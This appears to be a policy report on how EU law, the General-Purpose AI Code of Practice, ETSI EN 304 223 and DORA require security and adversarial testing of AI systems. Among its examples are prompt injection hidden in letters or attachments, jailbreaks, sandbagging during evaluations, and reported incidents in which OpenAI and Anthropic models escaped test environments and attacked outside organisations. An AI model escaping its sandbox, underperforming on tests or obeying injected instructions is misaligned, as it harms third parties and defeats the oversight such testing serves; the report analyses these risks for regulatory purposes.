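| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Article 15(5) | Went out for public comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Went out for public comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Article 17 | Went out for public comment in October 2025, with publication forecast for 31 January 2027 |

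The forecast comes from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, an entry in a standards catalogue. In June 2026, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* still listed the cybersecurity draft as "Not Harmonized". DIN took comments on that draft in Germany until 15 July. The drafting committee must address such comments before finishing a standard, which the Commission must then cite. In late 2026, providers can therefore use the drafts as a guide, but following them does not yet give them the presumption of conformity.

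The cybersecurity draft, which SIST issued in Slovenia in July, would go much further on testing than the Act. Its clause 11, "Verification and testing requirements", has separate headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, and "Composite and red-team testing". It also covers acceptance criteria, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and when in a system's life to test. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 does not mention by name.

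The draft has a heading for red teaming, but whether it is compulsory will depend on whether the finished clause uses "shall" or "should", and on any conditions attached. The part on red teaming is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to prescribe a method in much detail. The draft's introduction also allows alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. A small company could try to use this to avoid red teaming, but would have to explain why it could not hire a red team.

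CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) is less specific. Its testing clause covers test plans, tests in real-world conditions and reporting. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so providers would decide what counts as a pass. It also defines testing so broadly that reading a design specification or a user guide would count, but this would not satisfy Article 9, which requires the provider to test the AI system itself.

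The quality management draft covers the company's routines. Its purpose, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, is to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give this presumption. Article 17 requires written procedures for tests before, during and after development, and a stated frequency for them. Testing once, before launch, would count as a stated frequency, but a provider might struggle to defend it for a system it retrains every month.

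### Who checks the tests

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends on the kind of system.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed biometric uses, such as remote face recognition | An outside body, unless the provider has followed harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
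| All other listed uses, including credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

The outside bodies are called notified bodies because national authorities notify the Commission of the organisations they have approved. A notified body can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. This gives a biometric company a reason to attack its own system thoroughly before the assessment, while a credit-scoring company does not face a notified body before launch.

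The credit-scoring company is in a similar position to Birch, the imaginary developer that wrote a vague safety framework and then followed it. But Birch only had to follow its own framework, while the company must also meet Article 15. If the company's system turns out to be easy to manipulate, an authority can find a violation even though the system passed every test the company set.

Market surveillance authorities can ask for a provider's records, order it to fix the system, and have the system withdrawn. A provider that breaches these requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps.

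### What the technical file must contain

An authority that examines a system will start with the technical documentation, which the provider has to draw up before launch. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents, "as applicable" to the system. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the file must describe:

- the testing procedures and the data used in them
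- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements
- any potentially discriminatory impacts
- the cybersecurity measures in place.

It must also include the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

Because the file must include all test reports, a provider that ran four tests and failed the first three can't include only the fourth report. The signature means that a named person has vouched for each report and may have to explain it if the system fails. The file must contain considerably more than the summaries California requires of frontier developers, but it isn't public. The provider keeps it for ten years and shows it to authorities on request.

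Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to create. It reduces their paperwork but does not exempt them from the tests.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The reasons given in its preamble are the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

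The Omnibus moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model indefinitely without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A lender could therefore put a scoring system into service in November 2027 and never have to test it under Article 9 unless it significantly changed the design. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

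The delay is understandable, because it is unfair to fine companies for lacking "appropriate" security before anyone has explained what that means. The open-ended grace period for old systems is harder to defend, because they are no safer than new ones and attackers have had longer to study them.

### A credit-scoring system without a red team

Suppose a company sells banks a system that scores loan applicants. It is a conventional statistical model that uses answers on a form, bank transactions and repayment history. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose obligations are due in December 2027.

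The company could probably comply without a red team, but it would have to identify who might attack the system and then show with tests that its defences work. The tests and thresholds below are invented.

| Attack | Test with a fixed script | Threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A loan broker changes answers to turn refusals into approvals | A program takes 2,000 refused applications and tries every permitted change to up to three answers that banks do not verify | No more than 1% become approvals |
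| A fraud ring repays many small loans so that the model learns to trust people like its members | Staff retrain a copy of the model with 0.5% planted records | The approval rate for the ring's profile rises by no more than 2 percentage points |
| An outsider queries the system to learn whether a person's data was used in training | Staff run a published attack on an equal mix of people who were and were not in the training data | The attack is right no more than 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50% |

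If the first test turned 46 refusals into approvals, the rate would be 46 ÷ 2,000, or 2.3%, and the system would fail. The company might then ask banks to verify an applicant's length of employment, stop the program from changing that answer, and run the test again. If 9 refusals became approvals this time, the rate would be 0.45%, and the system would pass.

The file would need both reports, the reasons for each threshold, and an explanation of why a fixed script was enough. A good explanation would be that the form has few fields, so the program can try every change a broker could make. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, includes completed robustness test reports among the evidence for Article 15. It calls for tests under difficult or imperfect conditions as well as normal ones.

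The 0.45% figure understates the risk from a fraudulent broker. A probabilistic threshold suits accidents, which affect applications more or less at random, but a broker who discovers one of the nine combinations that work can coach every suitable client to use it. The company should therefore examine each of the nine successes instead of stopping once the system passes. Article 9 does not state this explicitly, but a provider that knew of an easy trick and did not fix it would find it hard to argue that its system is resilient.

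The company has a much weaker case for skipping the red team if it adds a language model that reads employers' letters. An applicant could then hide instructions in a letter. No program can try every possible wording, so passing a stored list of attacks would be weak evidence that the system could withstand a determined fraudster. The Act still would not require a red team by name, but the company would struggle to justify its security as "appropriate" without one.

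The company might also need help from the language model's supplier. The Act requires a written agreement between them that covers the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine, which a supplier could face if it refuses all access for security testing.

### Where the Cyber Resilience Act also applies

Some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. It requires manufacturers to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security. This duty continues after the sale for as long as the manufacturer must support the product, normally at least five years. The law's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for listed uses.

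Like Article 9, the Cyber Resilience Act requires testing without naming red teaming or penetration testing. It adds that testing must be "regular", so one test before launch is not enough. It also covers ordinary software flaws, such as an unprotected admin page, which the AI cybersecurity draft leaves to other standards.

A company covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act does not have to prove its cybersecurity twice. Under a provision that the Omnibus copied into the AI Act, a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so a company that tests its servers but ignores data poisoning cannot claim to have satisfied both laws. Companies must also meet the AI Act's separate requirements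 on accuracy and robustness.

Both laws would cover the credit-scoring company if it sold its system as software for banks to install. A bank that built the same system just for its own use would not be selling a product, so only the AI Act's testing duty would apply.

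## The EU AI Act on the most capable models: adversarial testing required by law

The EU AI Act mostly lets providers of high-risk systems choose their own tests, but it requires adversarial testing for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 55, providers "shall" evaluate these models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to identify and reduce systemic risks. Measuring only what a model knows does not meet this requirement.

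The article does not specify how many attacks to try, who should try them or what result should stop a release. A voluntary Code of Practice provides much of this detail but also gives providers several ways to do less.

### Who has to test

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The EU rule has no revenue threshold, so it can reach smaller companies than California's main duties do. For models that were on the market before the duty began, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

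The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected the duty to bind only about 5 to 15 companies. But their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, a company could have to run the full set of tests on a model that is ordinary by 2027, even if it would have been remarkable in 2024.

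The required tests address systemic risks, which must stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. A few hundred fraudulent refunds at one shop would not qualify, so the tests do not cover the problem facing the retailer with the refund agent.

### What the Commission can do

For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce Article 55. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

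*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates AI models. The Commission can demand the same access as the provider's employees, including access to the source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. It can make the provider switch off logging so the provider can't see which attacks the testers try. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, after checking whether they had contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law.

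Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses access to its model for an evaluation or supplies misleading information.

The main constraint on enforcement is staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the new powers took effect. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit, and they pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff far more than a government normally does. A team of 36 can probably examine only a few models closely at a time, so the Commission will have to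 rely on providers' own reports for the rest.

### From training to release under the Code

Birch, the imaginary developer that released a model in California after running only a biology benchmark, now wants to sell its next model in the EU. If it signs the Code, it commits to the following steps, in order.

1. **During development.** Birch runs light evaluations at trigger points that it has chosen and justified in advance, such as each doubling of the computing power spent on training. These can be automatic and do not have to meet the Code's full standards of rigour.
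2. **Before release.** It carries out a full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again.
3. **At release.** It gives the AI Office a Model Report with the results and its reasons for going ahead.
4. **After release.** It monitors the model in use and updates the report if its reasons no longer hold. For its most capable models, it normally owes an update at least every six months.

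Every full assessment has to cover four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

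The first three overlap heavily with California's definition of catastrophic risk, but California has no equivalent of the fourth. Birch must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

### Which tests count

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour nobody predicted. Red teaming appears only in a list of example methods, along with benchmarks, question sets and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help.

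Birch still has to attack its own model, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing regardless of the examples in the Code. Appendix 3.3 of the Code also requires evaluations to assess whether safeguards withstand attackers who jailbreak the model or fine-tune it (train it further to remove its restrictions). The more a provider relies on its safeguards, the more thorough this assessment must be. If Birch argues that its model knows too little to help with a bioweapon, it mainly needs evidence of what the model can do. It has to make a serious attempt to break the model's refusals if it argues instead that the model could help but refuses.

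Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers have to be at least as good at this as the attackers in the risk scenario. They also have to match the conditions in which people are likely to use the model, including the tools it can access. If the scenario is a criminal gang that connects the model to hacking software, testing it in a plain chat window would not be enough. CAISI's experiments suggest that a provider using only stock attacks could also badly underestimate what the gang would achieve.

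Testers also have to guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms during a test. Conventional penetration testers don't have this problem, because a server does not deliberately change how it works when someone tests it.

The Code's standards of rigour would rule out many casual exercises. Results must be accurate within the test (internal validity), for instance because the sample is large enough and the test questions were not in the training data. They must also be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test (external validity), and other people must be able to reproduce them.

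Under Appendix 3.4, an evaluation team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the subject, and the Code suggests indicators such as a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. The team should get enough computing power and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It also needs enough time, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

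### Outside evaluators and the Model Report

Under Appendix 3.5, Birch needs qualified independent evaluators as well as its own team. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An ordinary fee for one evaluation would probably be acceptable, but a testing firm that earned most of its income from Birch would have trouble meeting the definition.

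After release, Birch also has to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not sue them or cut them off for their findings if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. Without this protection, an evaluator who feared losing access would have a reason to tone down a critical report. Birch normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning what they found.

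The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how the testers ran and scored each test. It must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If Birch claimed that its model had resisted determined attackers, the samples might show that the testers had only asked the model for a bomb recipe and stopped when it refused. A developer's summary under SB 53 could leave out all of this information.

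But the full report goes to the AI Office, not to the public. Birch has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

### Testing the provider's own security

Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so Birch could test the model's refusals thoroughly and still be responsible for a dangerous model if the weights were stolen.

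The Code asks each provider to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. At a minimum these include insiders and outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Appendix 4.5 then lists ways to check that the defences work:

- frequent red teaming of network and physical access
- regular independent security reviews, if the provider's own expertise is inadequate
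- bug bounties, which reward members of the public for reporting flaws in public-facing systems
- periodic tests of staff integrity.

This testing is much closer to a penetration test than to an attack on a model. The testers might try to enter a data centre with a borrowed badge or reach the model's weights through an engineer's laptop. The Code does not define "frequent", and it accepts other measures that achieve the same objective. It also exempts a model from all its security commitments if a more capable one is free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

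### Where providers still choose

The Code limits a developer's choice of tests but leaves some discretion. Its recitals make the depth of testing proportionate to the risk, and many of its measures require whatever is "appropriate". It also sets no common pass mark. Birch defines its own levels of risk, decides which of them it can accept and adds a safety margin. It then commits not to release a model that fails the criteria Birch has written.

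A further exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Suppose Birch releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has been through the full process. It can treat the new version as similarly safe for a particular risk if all of these conditions hold:

- Birch does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
- The new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from small increases that do not matter.
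- Birch knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

Birch then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. This is reasonable for a weaker model if the earlier assessment was sound. However, any model released before the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve as the comparison, even if nobody assessed it under the Code, as long as there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This loophole matters less over time because few new frontier models will score as low as one from mid-2025. The exemption also applies only to the Code's commitments. Article 55 makes no exception for similar models, so a cautious provider would still run and document some adversarial tests.

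The other exemption from outside evaluation applies when a provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it fails to appoint one, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its Model Report why it had no outside evaluator.

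A provider could abuse this exemption by offering terms too unattractive for any qualified evaluator to accept. The AI Office would have to detect this from the provider's own account of its search. A shared understanding of who counts as qualified would help, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

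A recital in the Code also states that providers may achieve equal or better safety through other, more efficient means, and recommends recognising these as advances. Birch might replace part of its human red team with an AI system that writes attacks, but it would have to show that the results are at least as good.

### What signing proves

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, so it may not matter for some small signatories.

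According to the Commission's page, signatories can show compliance "by adhering to the code", so signing alone does not prove that a company has tested anything. If Birch signed and then released a model after running only its biology benchmark, the signature would not protect it. Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but even full adherence does not carry the presumption of conformity that such a standard gives.

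Signing the Code can affect a fine, however. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission takes commitments made in codes of practice into account when it sets the amount, but the article does not specify that these commitments always reduce the fine. The Commission might be more lenient with a company that signed in good faith and fell short on one test than with one that signed and ignored the Code.

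A provider that does not sign the Code has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Alder, the other imaginary developer, might submit its red-team reports, the attacks it used, the testers' qualifications and its reasons for thinking the tests match the state of the art. It can organise the work differently from the Code, but it has to argue that each choice is adequate, whereas Birch can refer to a method the Commission has already endorsed.

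### Whether the Code asks too much

While the Code was being drafted, industry critics objected that outside evaluation went beyond the law. They had a good textual argument, since Recital 114 of the EU AI Act allows internal testing as an alternative and Article 55 does not mention outside testers. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it included measures that went far beyond the Act's scope.

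The final text kept outside evaluation as the default but added the two exemptions, one for similarly safe models and one for providers that search for an evaluator and cannot find one. It also offers smaller companies help from the AI Office. The exemptions are a partial concession, since a provider with a new flagship model still has to let in an outside evaluator if one is willing.

The critics are right about the Act, but their argument about the Code is weaker because it binds only the companies that sign it. A provider that considers in-house testing sufficient can decline to sign and make its case to the Commission. But the officials who judge that case have already approved the Code as adequate, so they will probably measure other approaches against it. An in-house team would then need to show that it was free to report bad results and that its attacks were as demanding as an outsider's.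 That seems fair to ask of a company that wants to be the only judge of its own model before release.

### How much access evaluators should get

An outside evaluator can do little with only a login and three days. The Code calls for adequate access, information and time but gives few exact amounts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make evaluators' access easier to describe, and matches each level to one of the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

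| Level | What evaluators can do | Information they get | When it might suit | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2, grey box | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
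| AL3, white box | See all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation | More innovative methods |

More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability. With only black-box access, they may see the model refuse to write malicious code without knowing whether it lacks the skill or was trained to refuse. Evaluators who can fine-tune the model can remove the refusals and find out. More access and time can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a test that gave a surprising result and learn more about how the developer ran its own tests.

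The drawbacks are the risk of leaks and the extra work for the developer. An evaluator could expose trade secrets or learn ways around the safeguards that criminals could use. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and interfaces that allow deeper analysis without handing over the weights. They acknowledge that some privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale.

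The proposal's access levels are useful for negotiating contracts between providers and evaluators, but a provider should not assume that AL1 is enough. The Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, so AL1's black-box access would be hard to defend for a new flagship model. The Commission's own testers can demand access equivalent to AL3.

The time given to evaluators may be the easiest shortfall to check. Charnock and colleagues report that the testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Anthropic had signed the Code, which gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period. This suggests that early practice fell well short of what the drafters intended, though it does not prove a breach, because the figure is only an example and other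 evaluations may have made up for the short time.

### The first enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models.

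Two incidents that summer made the questions more urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. At a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

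According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

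*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So no provider has yet paid a fine for poor adversarial testing, and no decision shows how much testing the Commission considers enough.

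The investigations may instead depend on whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Both happened during testing, and Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources believe the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports them, since it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. One could reply that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release, so Article 55 does not apply to them yet.

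The lawyers' reading would leave a gap. To find out what a model can do, providers often have to run their most dangerous tests before release, on a version with few safeguards and access to hacking tools. The Code calls for sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to reduce the risk of a model escaping with its own weights. If the exemption covers all testing before release, the Commission could penalise a provider for selling a model without an adversarial test but might have no power under the Act over a provider whose careless testing let the model attack another company.

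The Commission also has to decide how far to trust what providers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results. The Commission already has the legal power to check them. If it used that power on Birch, it would send testers to attack the model and compare their findings with Birch's Model Report.

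## ETSI EN 304 223 and EU financial rules: security tests as a baseline duty

Article 55 binds only the providers of the most capable models. Two European rules that come from cybersecurity are relevant to many more organisations. Both require security testing, but the testing they require is very different. EN 304 223 is a voluntary standard for AI, and its section on testing takes up about half a page. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a law for financial firms, and it requires the largest of them to let a red team attack their live systems for at least 12 weeks.

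### From a British code to a European standard

The UK Government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code covers AI systems from design to disposal. It is voluntary, as Sotiropoulos notes in the government-commissioned *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. The government planned to develop the code into a global standard through ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.

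ETSI issued a technical specification in April 2025 and a full European standard that December. The standard, EN 304 223 (ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, 2025), sets out 13 principles for systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI. It excludes systems that academics build only for research. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also draws on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

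National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published ETSI's text as a national standard in 2026. Neither step requires companies to follow it.

Estonia's catalogue entry for ETSI EN 304 223 lists no related EU directive or regulation, so a company that follows the standard does not get a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The numbering can cause confusion because ETSI has 17 other drafts in the EN 304 series that were written for the Cyber Resilience Act and are intended to become harmonised standards, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI launches approval process supporting Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports.

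No law appears to require EN 304 223, and no public buyer appears to have made it a general condition of purchase. It could still spread through contracts. Under the standard, a company that works with an outside provider "shall" carry out due diligence and "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard too.

### What the standard requires of testers

EN 304 223 divides most duties between two roles. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a system operator builds it into its own business and maintains it. The retailer that connected a rented model to its refund tool is probably both. If it had bought the finished agent from a supplier, it would normally be only the operator.

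Principle 9, on testing and evaluation, has six provisions.

| Provision | Who | Verb | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developer | Shall | Ensure that every model, application and system it releases has been through testing as part of a security assessment |
| 5.2.5-2 | Operator | Shall | Test the system before deployment, with the developer's support |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Should | Use independent security testers with skills relevant to the system |
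| 5.2.5-3 | Developer | Should | Share its findings with the operator |
| 5.2.5-4 | Developer | Should | Check that outputs do not let others reconstruct hidden parts of the model or its training data |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developer | Should | Check that outputs do not give others unintended influence over the system |

Only the first two are necessary for conformity, and neither sets a method or a pass mark. The standard never mentions red teaming or penetration testing. The operator's duty is particularly loose because it refers to "testing" rather than security testing, so an operator might argue that running 500 ordinary refund requests through the system was enough.

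The retailer could not use that argument as a developer, because a developer's test must be part of a security assessment. Another provision requires both roles to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Testing against a short list of stock attacks might be enough to support a claim that they can, as with Article 15 of the AI Act.

ETSI EN 304 223 recommends independent testers but does not require them. The retailer could therefore claim conformity even if the engineer who built the refund agent were the only person to test it.

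The operator also has no firm right to see the developer's test results. But if a developer finds a threat it cannot resolve, it "shall" tell the operator, who "shall" tell the end-users. A supplier that knows its agent obeys instructions hidden in attachments, and can't fix this, has to warn the retailer. The supplier doesn't have to disclose which tests the agent passed, so the retailer may not learn which attacks the supplier never tried.

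Two other provisions in the standard cover repeat testing. Developers and operators "shall" re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the retailer cannot simply copy the scores its model supplier published. After a major update, developers "should" carry out new security tests. The second provision is weaker, which is odd because an update can undo a defence that previously worked.

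The company judges its own testing unless a customer or auditor checks it. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing conformity. A company that skips the tests cannot honestly claim to follow the standard, but ETSI cannot fine it.

### Yearly tests and threat-led tests under DORA

DORA has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other kinds of financial firm. All but the smallest must run a testing programme and, at least once a year, carry out "appropriate tests" on every system that supports a critical or important function. Roughly, a function is critical or important if its failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or services.

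The law gives examples of such tests, including penetration tests, source code reviews and questionnaires. It introduces them with "such as", so firms can choose which to use. But the testers must be independent, although a firm can use its own staff if it avoids conflicts of interest. The firm must also have procedures for fixing every problem the tests reveal.

A smaller group of firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team imitates the attackers most likely to target that firm. The tests take place at least every three years, though an authority can change the interval for a given firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out who takes part.

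| Type of firm | Selected by default if |
|---|---|
| Bank | It is systemically important, globally or nationally, or belongs to a group that is |
| Payment institution | It handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the previous two calendar years |
| Electronic money institution | It passed the same mark, or had more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding |
| Central securities depository or central counterparty | Always |
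| Electronic trading venue | It has the largest national market share, or more than 5% of the EU market, in certain instruments |
| Insurer | It passes an initial size screen and a higher threshold, such as €3 billion in premiums |

Authorities can exempt a firm on the list if its risks do not justify the test, and they can add other firms. The retailer is not a financial firm, so neither tier of testing applies to it.

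### How a threat-led test runs

Suppose a large bank has an agent like the retailer's, which reads customers' emails and releases payments. The bank's test would go through these stages:

1. **Preparation.** The authority notifies the bank that a test is due. The bank appoints a small control team to manage it and has six months to submit a document setting out which critical functions the testers will attack. The bank's management body and the authority both approve the document. The staff who defend the bank's systems, known as the blue team, are not told.
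2. **Threat intelligence.** Outside specialists spend about four weeks studying the bank and the groups that might attack it. They propose scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. No more than one can rest on a speculative future threat.
3. **Attack.** The red team attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, aiming for agreed targets called flags. A flag might be a payment to an account that the testers control. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login.
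4. **Joint review.** Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the red and blue teams replay it together, comparing what the attackers did with what the defenders noticed. They also hold a purple-team exercise, in which both sides work on the weaknesses found and on anything the red team could not test.
5. **Repairs.** Once the authority has accepted both teams' reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a plan that gives the cause of each problem, the proposed fix and the people responsible.

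The authority then attests that the test followed the rules. A bank can receive this attestation even if the red team captured every flag, provided that the bank ran the test properly and submitted its plans. This is sensible, because a bank that needed a good score would have a reason to propose easy scenarios.

The authority follows the whole process. Its test managers receive weekly updates, and it can object to the bank's choice of testers. Under NIST's control CA-8, by contrast, a US agency sets the scope itself. Each member state also sets penalties for banks that do not comply with DORA.

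### When an AI system falls in scope

DORA covers AI systems without having to mention them. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, explains in *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025) that AI systems are a subset of DORA's "network and information systems", and it treats the model itself as a software asset. AI in a critical or important function needs more extensive controls than a self-service assistant that people fully supervise.

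BaFin states that this guidance defines no supervisory expectations, and the duty to test comes from DORA. Press and legal commentary can still make the guidance look like a new rule. QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk* reports that BaFin pointed to simulated data poisoning and evasion attacks, as well as penetration tests for AI-specific flaws. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) says that firms must fully embed AI systems in their existing testing frameworks, but also notes that the guidance is non-binding. A firm can argue that another method is more appropriate for its system.

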